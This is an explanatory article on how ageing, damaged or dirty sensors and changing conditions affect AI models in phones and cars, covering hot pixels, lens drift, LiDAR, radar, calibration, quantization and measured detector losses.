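# Security and reliability of AI models on smartphones and in cars as sensors age and conditions change

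## What does an AI model on a phone or in a car depend on?

Phones and cars are edge devices, meaning that they run AI models locally, and many of their models work without sending data to a data centre. A phone unlocks when a model matches its owner's face, and a car brakes when a model detects a pedestrian in a camera image. These models take their input from sensors: cameras, microphones, motion sensors, radar, and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A model can give wrong answers because a sensor has aged or been damaged, because the conditions of use differ from those in the training data, or because the training data contained mistakes. Attackers can cause any of these problems deliberately, so reliability and security overlap. For example, a sticker placed over a lens affects the image in much the same way as mud.

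### From scene to decision

When a person steps off the kerb ahead of a car at dusk, the car's camera lens focuses light from the scene onto the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells turn the light into electrical signals, which a converter turns into numbers. This first digital record is commonly called a RAW image, the term used in *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on object detection. In most colour cameras each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so a RAW image holds only one colour per pixel.

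The image signal processor (ISP) is the chip stage that turns these raw values into the picture a model receives. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel. White balance and colour correction follow, then tone mapping (which compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one), denoising, sharpening and gamma correction (which spaces the brightness levels to suit the eye). Errors from one step carry over into the next. Camera makers designed these steps for human viewers, and smoothing that makes a night photograph pleasant can also remove the faint edge of a dark coat.

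In good light, the processing done by the image signal processor (ISP) seems to matter little. *RAWild* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which image-recognition networks kept their accuracy after researchers bypassed most of the ISP. The processing seems to matter more in low light. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) compares a default ISP with RAW-Adapter, a learned replacement that developers train together with the detector. Their detection scores were nearly equal on ordinary photographs, at 88.3 and 88.7 out of 100, but on a low-light set the default ISP scored 58.4 and the replacement 62.1. Joint training also changes the detector, so the gain cannot be attributed to the ISP alone, but *Dark-ISP* (2025) also attributes poor detection in the dark to noise from the ISP. A software update to the ISP can therefore change a model's input suddenly, even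 though no part of the camera has worn.

The device then shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts. Shrinking it from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 divides every length by six, so a distant pedestrian 60 pixels tall becomes 10 pixels tall.

The model that receives this small picture is usually a reduced copy of the one its developers trained. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that the model fits on the device and runs fast. If the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, lie between −1 and 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the same weight becomes 0.333. Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the original memory and four-bit weights take an eighth, but the rounding introduces a small error into nearly every multiplication.

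Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) measured this trade-off on YOLO12, a family of object detectors, in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. They used mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and classifies objects. Eight-bit storage cut the largest model's time per image from 61.3 to 18.4 milliseconds and its mAP from 0.551 to 0.520. The smallest model, the kind most likely to end up on a phone, gained less speed and lost more accuracy, with mAP falling from 0.405 to 0.333. The tests ran on a desktop graphics card, so the speeds do not carry over to a phone or a car.

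Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits can reduce its accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. When Karimov and colleagues added moderate noise to the images, the medium-sized detector lost 31.6% of its score at 32 bits and 36.1% at 8 bits. Under blur, the 8-bit version did no worse than the 32-bit version. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reduced an image classifier called DeiT-small to 4 bits. Its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean images, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on images with severely reduced contrast. A second classifier, ResNet50, lost almost nothing under noise, but this is weak evidence that it tolerates compression, because its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, compared with 84 to 26 for DeiT-small. Both teams degraded their images by computer, and neither tested a worn camera.

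In the car, the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes with confidence below a threshold, say 0.5, and passes the rest to the programs that track the pedestrian, predict a path and decide whether to brake. With a lower threshold, the car detects more pedestrians but also brakes for more shadows.

Face unlock follows similar steps with a different camera. Apple's *Biometric security* describes them for Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones. The phone first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to create a depth map, and also captures a flat infrared image. The camera system digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's chip, where a neural network converts it into a mathematical representation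 of the face. The phone unlocks if this representation is close enough to the one stored when the owner enrolled. A threshold again determines how close is enough, and the two possible errors are locking out the owner and letting in a stranger.

### What sets edge devices apart from a data centre

*Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI on devices, says that local models answer sooner and keep private data on the device. The drawbacks it lists are limited computing power, memory and energy, and the difficulty of updating many scattered devices.

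These limits rule out some otherwise good ideas. In the ISP comparison above, RAW-Adapter took 158 milliseconds on a frame 3,840 pixels wide. A car at 50 km/h covers more than two metres in that time. Faster hardware would help, but the limits also change during use. Pittorino and Roveri (2026) point out in *Position Paper* that a hot device slows its processor, so the same model can meet its deadlines in the laboratory and miss them in the field.

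A phone stays in use for years and a car often for more than a decade, and their sensors age all that time. Hardware also varies, and a developer may ship the same model to phones with dozens of different camera modules, each with its own lens, noise and colours. Developers usually don't ship the training images with the model, because they are too large or privacy rules forbid it, so the device cannot compare new images with the old ones.

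Most edge devices also lack labels (the correct answers). If a detector misses a pedestrian and no accident follows, nobody records the mistake. Face unlock is a partial exception. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, when Face ID rejects a fairly close match and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds it to the stored data. The passcode serves as a label confirming that the face was the owner's, and Apple uses it to keep up with changes such as beards and make-up.

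Finally, strangers can reach the hardware more easily than they could in a data centre, which the operator can lock. Anyone can walk up to a parked car, and a thief can keep a stolen phone for weeks.

### Distribution shift and the ageing sensor

A model receives an input x, for which the correct answer is y. The training data follows a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of input and correct answer. The pairs that occur when the device is in use follow P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ, which can happen in several ways.

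In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a face-matching model trained on well-lit faces may have to recognise the phone's owner in a dark bedroom. In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but what each class looks like, P(x | y), stays the same. A car that used to drive on motorways starts a school run and encounters pedestrians far more often, though they look the same as before. In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. If a mother gives her phone to her daughter, the mother's face still produces the same pixels, but the phone should no longer unlock for her.

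None of these definitions separates the camera from the world in front of it. For that, write the input as

x = s_t(z)

where z is the scene and s_t is the sensor at age t, including everything between the scene and the model's input: lens, image sensor, ISP and resizing. The idea follows Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, who treat an observed image as a hidden description of the scene passed through a mapping that depends on the environment. Their mapping takes in lighting as well as the camera. Here lighting belongs to z, so that nightfall and a worn camera stay apart. Rain in the air is part of z too, and a raindrop on the lens is part of s_t.

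A model can fail because s_t has changed since training, because the scenes z have changed, or because the training pairs were wrong from the start. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, cleaning or replacing a camera won't help a model recognize wheelchair users if its training data contained none.

An attacker can target the same points. Shining a laser into the lens changes s_t, and holding up a photograph of the phone's owner changes z. Adding mislabelled images to the training set, which is called data poisoning, corrupts the pairs. Apple's design defends two of these points. A separate neural network checks the scene for photographs and masks. The camera also randomises the order of its captures and projects a pattern specific to the device. Both measures make it harder to substitute recorded data for a live face.

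Ageing usually causes covariate shift. If a camera lens yellows slightly, every image changes colour, so the input distribution P(x) changes, but a person on the kerb is still a person. Each yellowed image also still corresponds to one clean image, so an engineer who knew the tint could remove it and restore the model's original input. Eastwood and colleagues call this kind of change measurement shift. The model can tell the classes apart by recovering its old features, without learning new ones.

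Models that measure things are an exception. A car can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the angle at which their feet appear below the horizon. With the camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, a pedestrian whose feet appear 2.67 degrees below the horizon is 30 metres away. If the mount sags or twists by half a degree and nobody corrects for it, the same pedestrian appears to be about 25 or 37 metres away, depending on the direction of the tilt. The same pixels now correspond to a different true distance, so P(y | x) has changed, and this kind of ageing behaves like concept drift.

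A blocked lens is worse than either. Let z₁ be the street with the pedestrian and z₂ the same street without. If mud covers the lens, both scenes give the same dark image, so s_t(z₁) = s_t(z₂). Then f(s_t(z₁)) = f(s_t(z₂)) for any model f, and its answer must be wrong for one of the scenes. More training or a larger model cannot fix this. If the lens is fully covered and pedestrians appear in 2% of frames, a model using only the image can do no better than report a 2% chance every time. Always answering "no pedestrian" would be right 98% of the time but would miss every pedestrian. Earlier frames or another sensor may still supply the missing information.

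Most real degradation falls between the yellow lens and the muddy one. Noise, scratches and partial fog each destroy some of the information but only rearrange the rest.

### Faults, errors and failures

Car engineers use standard terms for the steps from a broken part to an accident. The terms come from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide from an engineering software company, reproduces them in an older wording. A fault is an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to ...", where an item is the system or function to which engineers apply the standard. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the true or correct one. A failure is the loss or reduction of the ability to perform a function as required.

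In the running case, a cracked seal that lets moisture into the camera is a fault, the detector's report of an empty road is an error, and the car not braking is a failure in both the standard's sense and the everyday one. The right term depends on the level of description. A failure of a component is a fault of the whole item, so a dead camera is a failure to its supplier and a fault to the engineer in charge of emergency braking.

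This vocabulary describes a worn sensor well but is poorly suited to a change of scene, because unforeseen operating conditions can also cause an error when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera and a detector that performs as designed may still miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and its guidelines exclude nominal performance, meaning how well a system performs when everything works. Defective training data is harder to classify. It resembles what the standard calls a systematic fault, which comes from design or specification, but that definition predates most current use of trained models in cars.

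Sensors that age in the same way can cause a common mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same manner. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault. A comparison between two cameras could fail for the same reason if they are the same model, were fitted on the same day and have been exposed to the same heat from the sun.

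### Calibration and confidence

Engineers use "calibration" to mean two things. Sensor calibration is the set of parameters that relate a sensor's readings to the physical world and to the other sensors, such as the camera's tilt in the distance example. Confidence calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives detections a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. More generally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. A car can have accurate sensor calibration and poor confidence calibration, or the reverse.

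A model's confidence can be well calibrated on one set of data and poorly calibrated on another. Suppose half the image regions in the training data contained a pedestrian, and a confidence of 0.8 correctly meant odds of 4 to 1 that a pedestrian was present. In use, only one region in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a change in frequency called label shift. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. The model still outputs 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the detection.

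A change in the sensor can do similar damage in another way. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 0.88, and scores of 6 and 0 give it 0.998. The formula doesn't measure how far the image is from anything in the training data. If a smear on the lens happens to widen the gap in favour of "no pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there, the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer.

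Pittorino and Roveri list among the main dangers for edge devices that a model's accuracy drops when its inputs shift away from the training data, while its confidence may stay high. Their position paper includes no measurements of its own, so it supports the possibility but doesn't show how often this happens. A car brakes or a phone unlocks when the model's confidence passes a threshold, and without labeled data from the field, the device can't directly check whether a confidence of 0.8 still means the model is right 80% of the time.

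## How do the sensors in phones and cars age?

Sensor ageing is a lasting change in a sensor's output caused by time, use, heat, radiation or wear. A pixel damaged by radiation stays damaged until someone replaces the camera, whereas mud on a lens and fog are temporary. Lasting and temporary problems can be hard to tell apart from a single image, since an old lens, a hot lens and a dirty lens can all blur the picture.

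### Telling ageing apart from dirt and weather

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin. They use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does, to include fog and glare. They also released a toolkit of software routines that add artificial faults to recorded sensor data. The table lists the five origins, with the number of routines for each sensor.

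| Origin | Example | Does it last? | Routines for camera / LiDAR / radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A LiDAR's laser loses power | Usually, and it often gets worse | 15 / 8 / 3 |
| Environmental | Rain, glare, or mud on a lens | Mostly not, though salt can corrode a seal for good | 13 / 10 / 11 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a camera relative to the LiDAR | Usually, until someone recalibrates | 4 / 2 / 3 |
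| Software | The sensor's own software drops or delays frames | Sometimes until a restart | 6 / 4 / 6 |
| Synergistic (a combination) | Moisture enters through a cracked lens and condenses | In part: the crack stays, the moisture varies | 3 / 3 / 3 |

Ageing faults fall mainly in the hardware and calibration rows, which also include sudden damage. A stone can crack a lens on a new car, and a bump in a car park can knock its camera out of line. So an engineer needs to know how a fault developed, as well as where it came from, to tell whether ageing caused it. Heat makes faults harder to classify because it can deform a sensor's housing, which is a hardware fault, and also shift its calibration over time.

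Slow calibration drift is especially hard to notice. Possenti and colleagues point out that each sensor still appears to work normally on its own, even though the positions it reports no longer agree with those from the other sensors. The car keeps driving, and the driver gets no warning that the disagreement has grown.

The toolkit has 94 routines, most with four severity levels. It labels every altered frame with the fault, the affected part and the severity. Public driving datasets mostly lack such labels, because the people who collected them concentrated on bad weather. The toolkit uses a physical formula to set the severity levels where one exists. For fog, it multiplies the strength of a LiDAR return from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ describes how much light the fog removes per metre and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. It relates σ to the visibility V by V = 3.912/σ.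 If visibility is 100 metres, a wall 50 metres away returns 2% of the light it would return in clear air.

For most other faults, the team set the levels by judgement and did not check them against worn sensors. The toolkit can ramp a weakening laser from "mild" to "extreme" within a single recording, but a real laser would presumably take years to weaken that much. Developers can use the toolkit to find out how much loss their model tolerates, but not when a car will reach that loss.

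### Hot pixels

Hot pixels are the best-measured form of ageing in cameras. A hot pixel is a light-sensitive cell that registers light even in complete darkness. Every cell leaks a little charge, but a damaged one leaks much more. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* (2022) attributes the damage to cosmic rays. The defect is permanent, and hot pixels accumulate over a camera's life.

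In the dark, a hot pixel's reading is roughly

reading = g × (b + r × t)

where t is the exposure time, r is the rate of the leak, b is a fixed offset that some hot pixels have, and g is the camera's amplification. A pixel that leaks 60% of its full range per second adds 2% to an exposure of 1/30 of a second, but only 0.06% to one of 1/1000. The same defect can therefore show up at night and vanish by day. If b is large, the pixel looks bright even at short exposures. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces to 1 micron*, concluded that pixels that seem to get stuck at a high value during a camera's life are in fact hot pixels.

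To find hot pixels, researchers take pictures in the dark at several exposure times and look for pixels whose readings rise in a straight line as exposure time increases. *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Meneses, 2021) gives an example of a true hot pixel and a false one that was only noise. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in the true hot pixel's readings and almost none in the false one's.

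From such counts, Chapman, Israel Koren and their colleagues derived an empirical law for how fast hot pixels appear:

D = k × √I / S³

D is the number of new hot pixels per year per square millimetre of sensor, S is the width of a pixel in micrometres, and k is a constant. I is the camera's ISO setting, which controls how strongly it amplifies the signal. A higher setting amplifies weak leaks until they count as defects, but it doesn't damage the sensor.

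Shrinking pixels from 2 micrometres to 1 multiplies D by 2³ = 8, and raising the ISO from 100 to 400 multiplies it by √4 = 2. Together, these changes make a camera gain visible hot pixels 16 times as fast per square millimetre. The exponents are approximate. Thomas (2016) measured pixels from 7 micrometres down to 1 and found that halving the width multiplied the rate by 8.9, which would make the combined factor about 18.

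These factors compare equal areas of sensor. If a manufacturer halves the pixel width but keeps the same number of pixels, the sensor shrinks to a quarter of its area. The eightfold increase in the rate of new hot pixels per unit area then becomes about a twofold increase for the whole sensor.

Calculating an absolute number requires k, which can be estimated from a worked case in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). In that case, a 360-square-millimetre sensor with 4-micrometre pixels collects 128 hot pixels in 1.4 years at ISO 6400 and in 3.2 years at ISO 3200. Solving the law for k gives about 0.20 from the first time and 0.13 from the second. The two values should agree, but the times differ by a factor of 2.3 where the square root of ISO would give 1.4, so any count based on them is rough.

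A phone camera with 12 million pixels, each 1.4 micrometres wide, has a sensor of about 23.5 square millimetres. With k between 0.13 and 0.20, the law predicts roughly 11 to 17 new hot pixels a year at ISO 100 and 60 to 100 a year at ISO 3200. A night photograph taken after three years of use would contain perhaps 180 to 300 hot pixels, or about one pixel in 50,000. These figures are extrapolated from a much larger sensor, so they give only an order of magnitude.

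### Why two hot pixels are worse than one

A few hundred bad pixels among 12 million would hardly matter if the ISP removed them all, and many ISPs try to. A common method compares each pixel with its nearest neighbours of the same colour. In the usual filter pattern, red pixels sit two places apart, so a 5-by-5 square centred on a red pixel contains eight other red ones. If those eight read about 40 and the centre pixel reads 200, the ISP can lower the 200 to the highest neighbouring value, about 40, with little risk of erasing real detail, because real scenes rarely contain a point of light so small that it falls on one pixel and none of its neighbours.

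If one of the eight neighbours is also hot and reads 200, the highest neighbouring value is 200, so the middle pixel no longer stands out and the ISP leaves both unchanged. A stricter rule, such as replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, would still correct both but would also erase more real detail, such as distant lights.

Later processing steps spread any defect that remains uncorrected. The simplest form of demosaicing fills in each pixel's missing colours by averaging the nearest pixels of each colour. A hot red pixel with an excess of 160 then adds 80 to the red value of each of the four pixels beside, above and below it, and 40 to each of the four at its corners, so one defect becomes a 3-by-3 patch. JPEG compression stores the image in blocks and rounds the numbers that describe each block, so an error in one spot can alter the whole block. Chapman and colleagues found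 that two hot pixels within a 5-by-5 square can damage an area of 16 by 16 pixels.

Such pairs are more common than one might expect because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of hot pixels. With 128 hot pixels there are 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 possible pairs, each with a small chance of being close together. For a 20-megapixel camera with that many hot pixels, *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* gives a 4.5% chance of at least one close pair. Twice as many hot pixels would raise the chance to about 17%. The phone in the example above would have a chance of roughly 15% to 33% after three years at ISO 3200, but only about 1% at ISO 100.

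A phone model that sorts saved photographs receives JPEG images, so the full spread of a hot pixel's damage matters there, but a car's detector often works on frames that were never compressed as JPEGs. Shrinking the frame also helps, because averaging 36 pixels into one divides the excess of a single hot pixel by 36. Meneses tested how easily people notice the damage, which doesn't show how much it disturbs a model.

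### Lenses and focus

A camera can also age without developing new bad pixels if the lens and the image sensor move relative to each other. Parts of a camera expand by different amounts when they warm up, and each cycle of heating and cooling strains the glue and solder that hold them together.

Laboratories speed this up with larger temperature swings than are normal in a car, then use the Coffin–Manson model to convert test cycles into years of use. In this model, the number of cycles a part survives falls as a power of the temperature swing. With an exponent of 2, one swing of 120 °C does as much damage as nine swings of 40 °C, because 120/40 = 3 and 3² = 9. With an exponent of 3, it would count as 27 swings, so the estimated years of use depend heavily on the exponent.

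*Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging* (Pandey et al., 2026) tested six production car cameras over 2,000 such cycles, equivalent to 80% of a camera's life under LV124, a car-industry test standard. It measured sharpness by how much contrast remained in fine detail. Images became slightly sharper during the first 250 cycles, then sharpness levelled off and declined slowly. At the end, all six cameras kept more than half the contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre.

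The cameras' focus did change, though. A lens focuses red and blue light at slightly different distances, and the plane of best focus moved from near the red focus towards the blue one. The team suspects that the image sensor had gradually moved forward. If so, fine red detail would become softer while blue detail became sharper, and this could go unnoticed in a single sharpness score. The change was regular enough for a statistical model to estimate a camera's age from its sharpness curves with an average error of 126 cycles, about 5% of a lifetime.

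The image sensor itself also held up well in a master's thesis, *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime* (2024). The thesis exposed a car image sensor, the AR0220AT, to repeated thermal shocks and checked for dead pixels, loss of image quality and lower confidence from an object detector. It aimed to predict how much life the sensor had left, but the sensor had changed too little to allow a prediction. The thesis judged the effect of ageing minor compared with that of heavy rain or fog.

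Heat also affects a camera immediately, which is easy to mistake for ageing. Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, warmed ten lenses from room temperature to 85 °C and saw their sharpness at 60 line pairs per millimetre change by about 10%. Their simulations suggested that lens elements had tilted or deformed unevenly. Much of this kind of change should disappear when the lens cools, unless a part has slipped or deformed permanently. Warm silicon also leaks more charge, so the same hot pixel is brighter in summer than in winter.

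A camera's sharpness and calibration can change together. In *Correlating Intrinsic Parameters and Sharpness for Condition Monitoring of Automotive Imaging Sensors*, Kettelgerdes, Böhm and Elger (2022) heated and cooled a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance with light much as LiDAR does. They could partly predict the loss of sharpness from calibration parameters such as focal length, because both depend on the shape of the optics. To isolate permanent change, an engineer must therefore compare earlier and later measurements taken at the same temperature. Otherwise, the temperature difference between January and July may look like years of ageing.

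The thermal tests support the view that car cameras age slowly, but they covered only six cameras, and temperature cycles in a chamber don't reproduce years of sunlight, grit, vibration or cosmic rays. Better evidence would come from removing cameras from cars after five or ten years and measuring them on the same bench as new ones. Neither Pandey's study nor the thesis included such measurements, so it is hard to say how well the conversion from cycles to years holds.

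### LiDAR

LiDAR has more ways to wear out than a camera, because it has to send light as well as receive it. Possenti and colleagues collect the main ones from earlier studies:

- The laser diode loses power, which shortens the range.
- The light detector becomes less sensitive or noisier, so distant objects disappear or false points appear.
- In spinning LiDARs, the scanning mechanism wears, which reduces the scan rate, the field of view and the resolution. LiDARs with tiny tilting mirrors suffer less from this.
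- Ageing timing circuits drop frames or lose synchronisation.
- Seals decay and let in dust and moisture, which scatter the laser light inside the housing.

A weaker laser shortens a LiDAR's range, but by a smaller percentage than the loss of power. If the beam falls entirely on one surface, such as a wall, the returning light decreases with the square of the distance, so the greatest distance at which the LiDAR can detect that surface is proportional to the square root of the laser's power. A laser that has lost 20% of its power keeps about 89% of its range (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), so a wall that was detectable from up to 100 metres away is now detectable only from within about 89 metres. In the fog example above, by contrast, fog removed 98% of the returning light at 50 metres.

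Timing errors instead shift the distance that LiDAR measures, D = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the pulse returns. If the clock drifts by one nanosecond, every object appears about 15 centimetres closer or farther away. This may hardly affect a detector trained on shapes, since all points shift together along their beams, but in a system that combines LiDAR with cameras, the LiDAR points will no longer line up exactly with the images.

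Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors*, built a test bench to measure such changes. It holds three short-range flash LiDARs from Continental, a car-parts maker. Flash LiDARs illuminate the whole scene at once and have no scanner to wear out. The bench heats and cools the running sensors between −10 and 85 °C, stopping at every 5 °C step. At each stop it turns them past calibration targets and past grey stripes that reflect 18%, 50% and 80% of the light, so that every part of the beam falls on each stripe.

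The team can use these recordings to track the laser's power across the beam, the number of dead pixels, the noise, the accuracy of the distances and the calibration parameters. The bench also logs the laser's current, voltage and temperature, which a car could read at little cost. If the current proved to rise as the beam fades, the car could estimate the wear without a test target.

The 2023 paper describes the bench and some sample data but reports no ageing results. One full cycle takes six hours, so the 2,000 cycles used in the camera test would take 500 days. Possenti and colleagues cite a 2026 study from the same group as a source on calibration drift from heat. That study covers how stable the geometry of such LiDARs is across temperatures and over their lifetime.

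Lee and Lee's *A study on self-diagnosis/prediction technology for LIDAR sensor of autonomous vehicles* describes another chamber test, in which the researchers kept the chamber at 80 °C and varied the temperature setting of the LiDAR's internal cooler. The laser diode failed first, through thermal runaway, in which heat leads to more heat. A hot diode turns less of its current into light and more into heat, so the cooler has to work harder and gives off more heat itself. The test shows which part fails first under extreme heat, but not how fast a laser fades at ordinary temperatures. A LiDAR that survives a heatwave may not have aged meaningfully.

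Field data on LiDAR ageing are scarce, and Kettelgerdes and colleagues give three likely reasons: manufacturers treat degradation data as sensitive, the sensors cost too much for most researchers to wear out several of them, and researchers had no agreed ageing procedure. Car makers may well have better figures from their suppliers, but outsiders can't check them. For now, there is less public evidence that LiDAR ages slowly than that cameras do.

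### Radar

Most car radars have no moving parts to wear out, but their amplifiers can lose gain and their antenna elements can fail. Possenti and colleagues note that radar hardware faults are less well documented than those of cameras and LiDAR, and their main source for gain loss and failed elements is a model of an airborne radar. If a fraction f of the elements fails, their toolkit reduces the gain by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels. With 10% of the elements gone, the loss is about 0.9 decibels, and the received power falls to 81% of its original level.

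This loss reduces the radar's range by much less than it reduces the power. For a small target, radar power falls with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back. It therefore falls with the fourth power of distance overall, and the range is proportional to the fourth root of the power. At 81% of the power, the radar keeps about 95% of its range, and at half the power it would keep 84%.

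A radar may detect objects reliably for many years while its measurements of their direction slowly become less accurate. If the radar's mount twists by one degree, a car 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to the side of its true position, which can be enough to place it in the wrong lane. Heat can also deform the packaging around the antenna and bend the beam.

### Motion sensors and microphones

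Phones use accelerometers and gyroscopes to count steps, follow movement and recognise gestures. Most of these sensors contain tiny silicon structures that move when the phone does, and the chip converts their movement into a number. Knocks, temperature changes and slow changes in stress in the chip's packaging can alter the structures' resting position. The sensor then has a bias, meaning it registers movement when there is none.

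A small bias can become a large error when software adds up the readings over time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the error in distance after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which comes to 18 metres after one minute. If a gyroscope is off by 0.01 degrees per second, the calculated angle is off by 0.6 degrees after a minute and 36 degrees after an hour. Either bias would barely affect a model that recognises gestures from two seconds of data.

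When a phone lies still, as it often does, its gyroscope should read almost zero and its accelerometer should measure only gravity, about 9.81 m/s². Software can compare the readings with these known values and subtract part of the bias. Few other sensors have such a convenient reference, although a single resting position doesn't reveal every error in an accelerometer. Temperature also matters, because a correction learned on a cool bedside table may not fit a phone in a hot car.

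Phone microphones usually contain a thin membrane behind a small opening. If the membrane or the electronics become less sensitive, the microphone records every sound more quietly. A 3-decibel loss, for example, leaves 71% of the original amplitude. The phone can amplify the signal to compensate, but this also amplifies the microphone's electrical noise, so a voice model may do worse with quiet speech than with loud speech.

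Lint or dust in a microphone's opening can weaken some pitches more than others. If high pitches suffer, an "s" and an "f" become harder to tell apart, and turning up the volume doesn't restore the difference. Cleaning may fix this, whereas a worn membrane needs replacing. The calculations above give the error for a given drift, but finding out how far a phone's sensors drift over several years requires measurements on used phones.

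## How much does a degraded sensor harm the model?

To measure how much a worn or dirty sensor matters, researchers run the same model on good data and on degraded data and compare the scores. If the model scores S_clean on the good data and S_deg on the degraded data, its relative loss is

loss = (S_clean − S_deg) / S_clean

A drop in mAP from 0.60 to 0.45 is a relative loss of 25%. To measure such losses, researchers either simulate a fault in recordings or use a sensor that they have damaged or covered.

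### Simulated faults and damaged sensors

Simulation makes the comparison fair because the clean and degraded images show the same scenes, so any drop in score must come from the fault. It can also produce many test examples without new recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, turned 7,481 LiDAR scenes into more than 1.1 million test examples by applying 25 faults at six severities.

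The main weakness is the severity scale, because its levels usually don't correspond to anything an engineer could measure on a worn sensor. The same is true of most of the 94 routines from Possenti and colleagues. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing software that tracks a vehicle's position by camera, avoids this problem for motion blur by calculating the blur from speed and exposure time. At 50 km/h, the camera moves 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. The toolkit's levels for lens dirt, however, are 15, 40, 80 and 150 particles, which don't correspond to a particular number of months on the road.

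Simulations also tend to add the fault to the finished image. The ISP can spread a real hot pixel over its neighbours, but a black dot added after this processing stays one pixel wide.

Tests with a damaged sensor include such effects, but a car can't drive down the same street twice in identical traffic, so part of any change in score may come from differences between the scenes. *REVIVE* (2026) combines real and simulated degradation. It takes the shapes of 75 real marks from a dataset of dirty windscreens, which has no matching clean pictures, and pastes them onto clean frames from another dataset. The way the dirt blocks and scatters light is still artificial.

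### A broken lens and a covered lens

In *VALISENS* (2025), Wan, Keen and colleagues tested real cameras in a German project where cars and roadside sensors share their detections. They first looked for slow ageing by running thermal cycles under LV124, the standard used in the six-camera test described earlier. They found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, but they call these tests initial and don't give the number of cameras or cycles. The result agrees with the earlier camera tests but isn't fully independent of that research, because Kettelgerdes, who led the LiDAR test bench work, is also on the VALISENS team.

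The team therefore concentrated on sudden faults. On a public test site, they ran a YOLO object detector with a clear lens, a broken lens and a lens partly covered by a leaf. The table also gives the F1-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found.

| Lens | Samples | mAP | Relative loss in mAP | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 | – | 0.74 |
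| Broken | 50 | 0.54 | 17% | 0.59 |
| Partly covered | 51 | 0.28 | 57% | 0.34 |

The samples are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. We can estimate them roughly by treating mAP as the share of objects found and assuming one object per sample. The standard error of a share p measured on n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 0.06 for the clear lens and 0.07 for the broken one. The difference between the two lenses was 0.11, with a standard error of √(0.06² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.09, so it could easily be chance. The difference between the clear and covered lenses was 0.37, about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

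This estimate is crude because mAP is not really a proportion. More objects per sample would make the error smaller, and frames taken seconds apart would make it larger because they show nearly the same scene. The test is also weak evidence about other cracks and leaves, since a leaf that blocks the sky would presumably do less harm than one that blocks the road.

Wan and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise camera faults from the image alone. They used recordings from the reliability tests, public driving datasets and faults they created physically. The most accurate of four models reached 97.2%. They chose another, with 96.7% accuracy, because it worked better on datasets it had not been trained on. It needed 10 milliseconds per image.

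High scores like these can be misleading if nearly identical images appear in both the training and test data. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found this kind of leakage, along with imprecise labels, in WoodScape, a dataset for detecting dirt on car cameras. Wan and colleagues used different datasets, so this finding doesn't show that their split between training and test images was faulty, but it is a reason to check it.

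### Which camera faults did older detectors tolerate?

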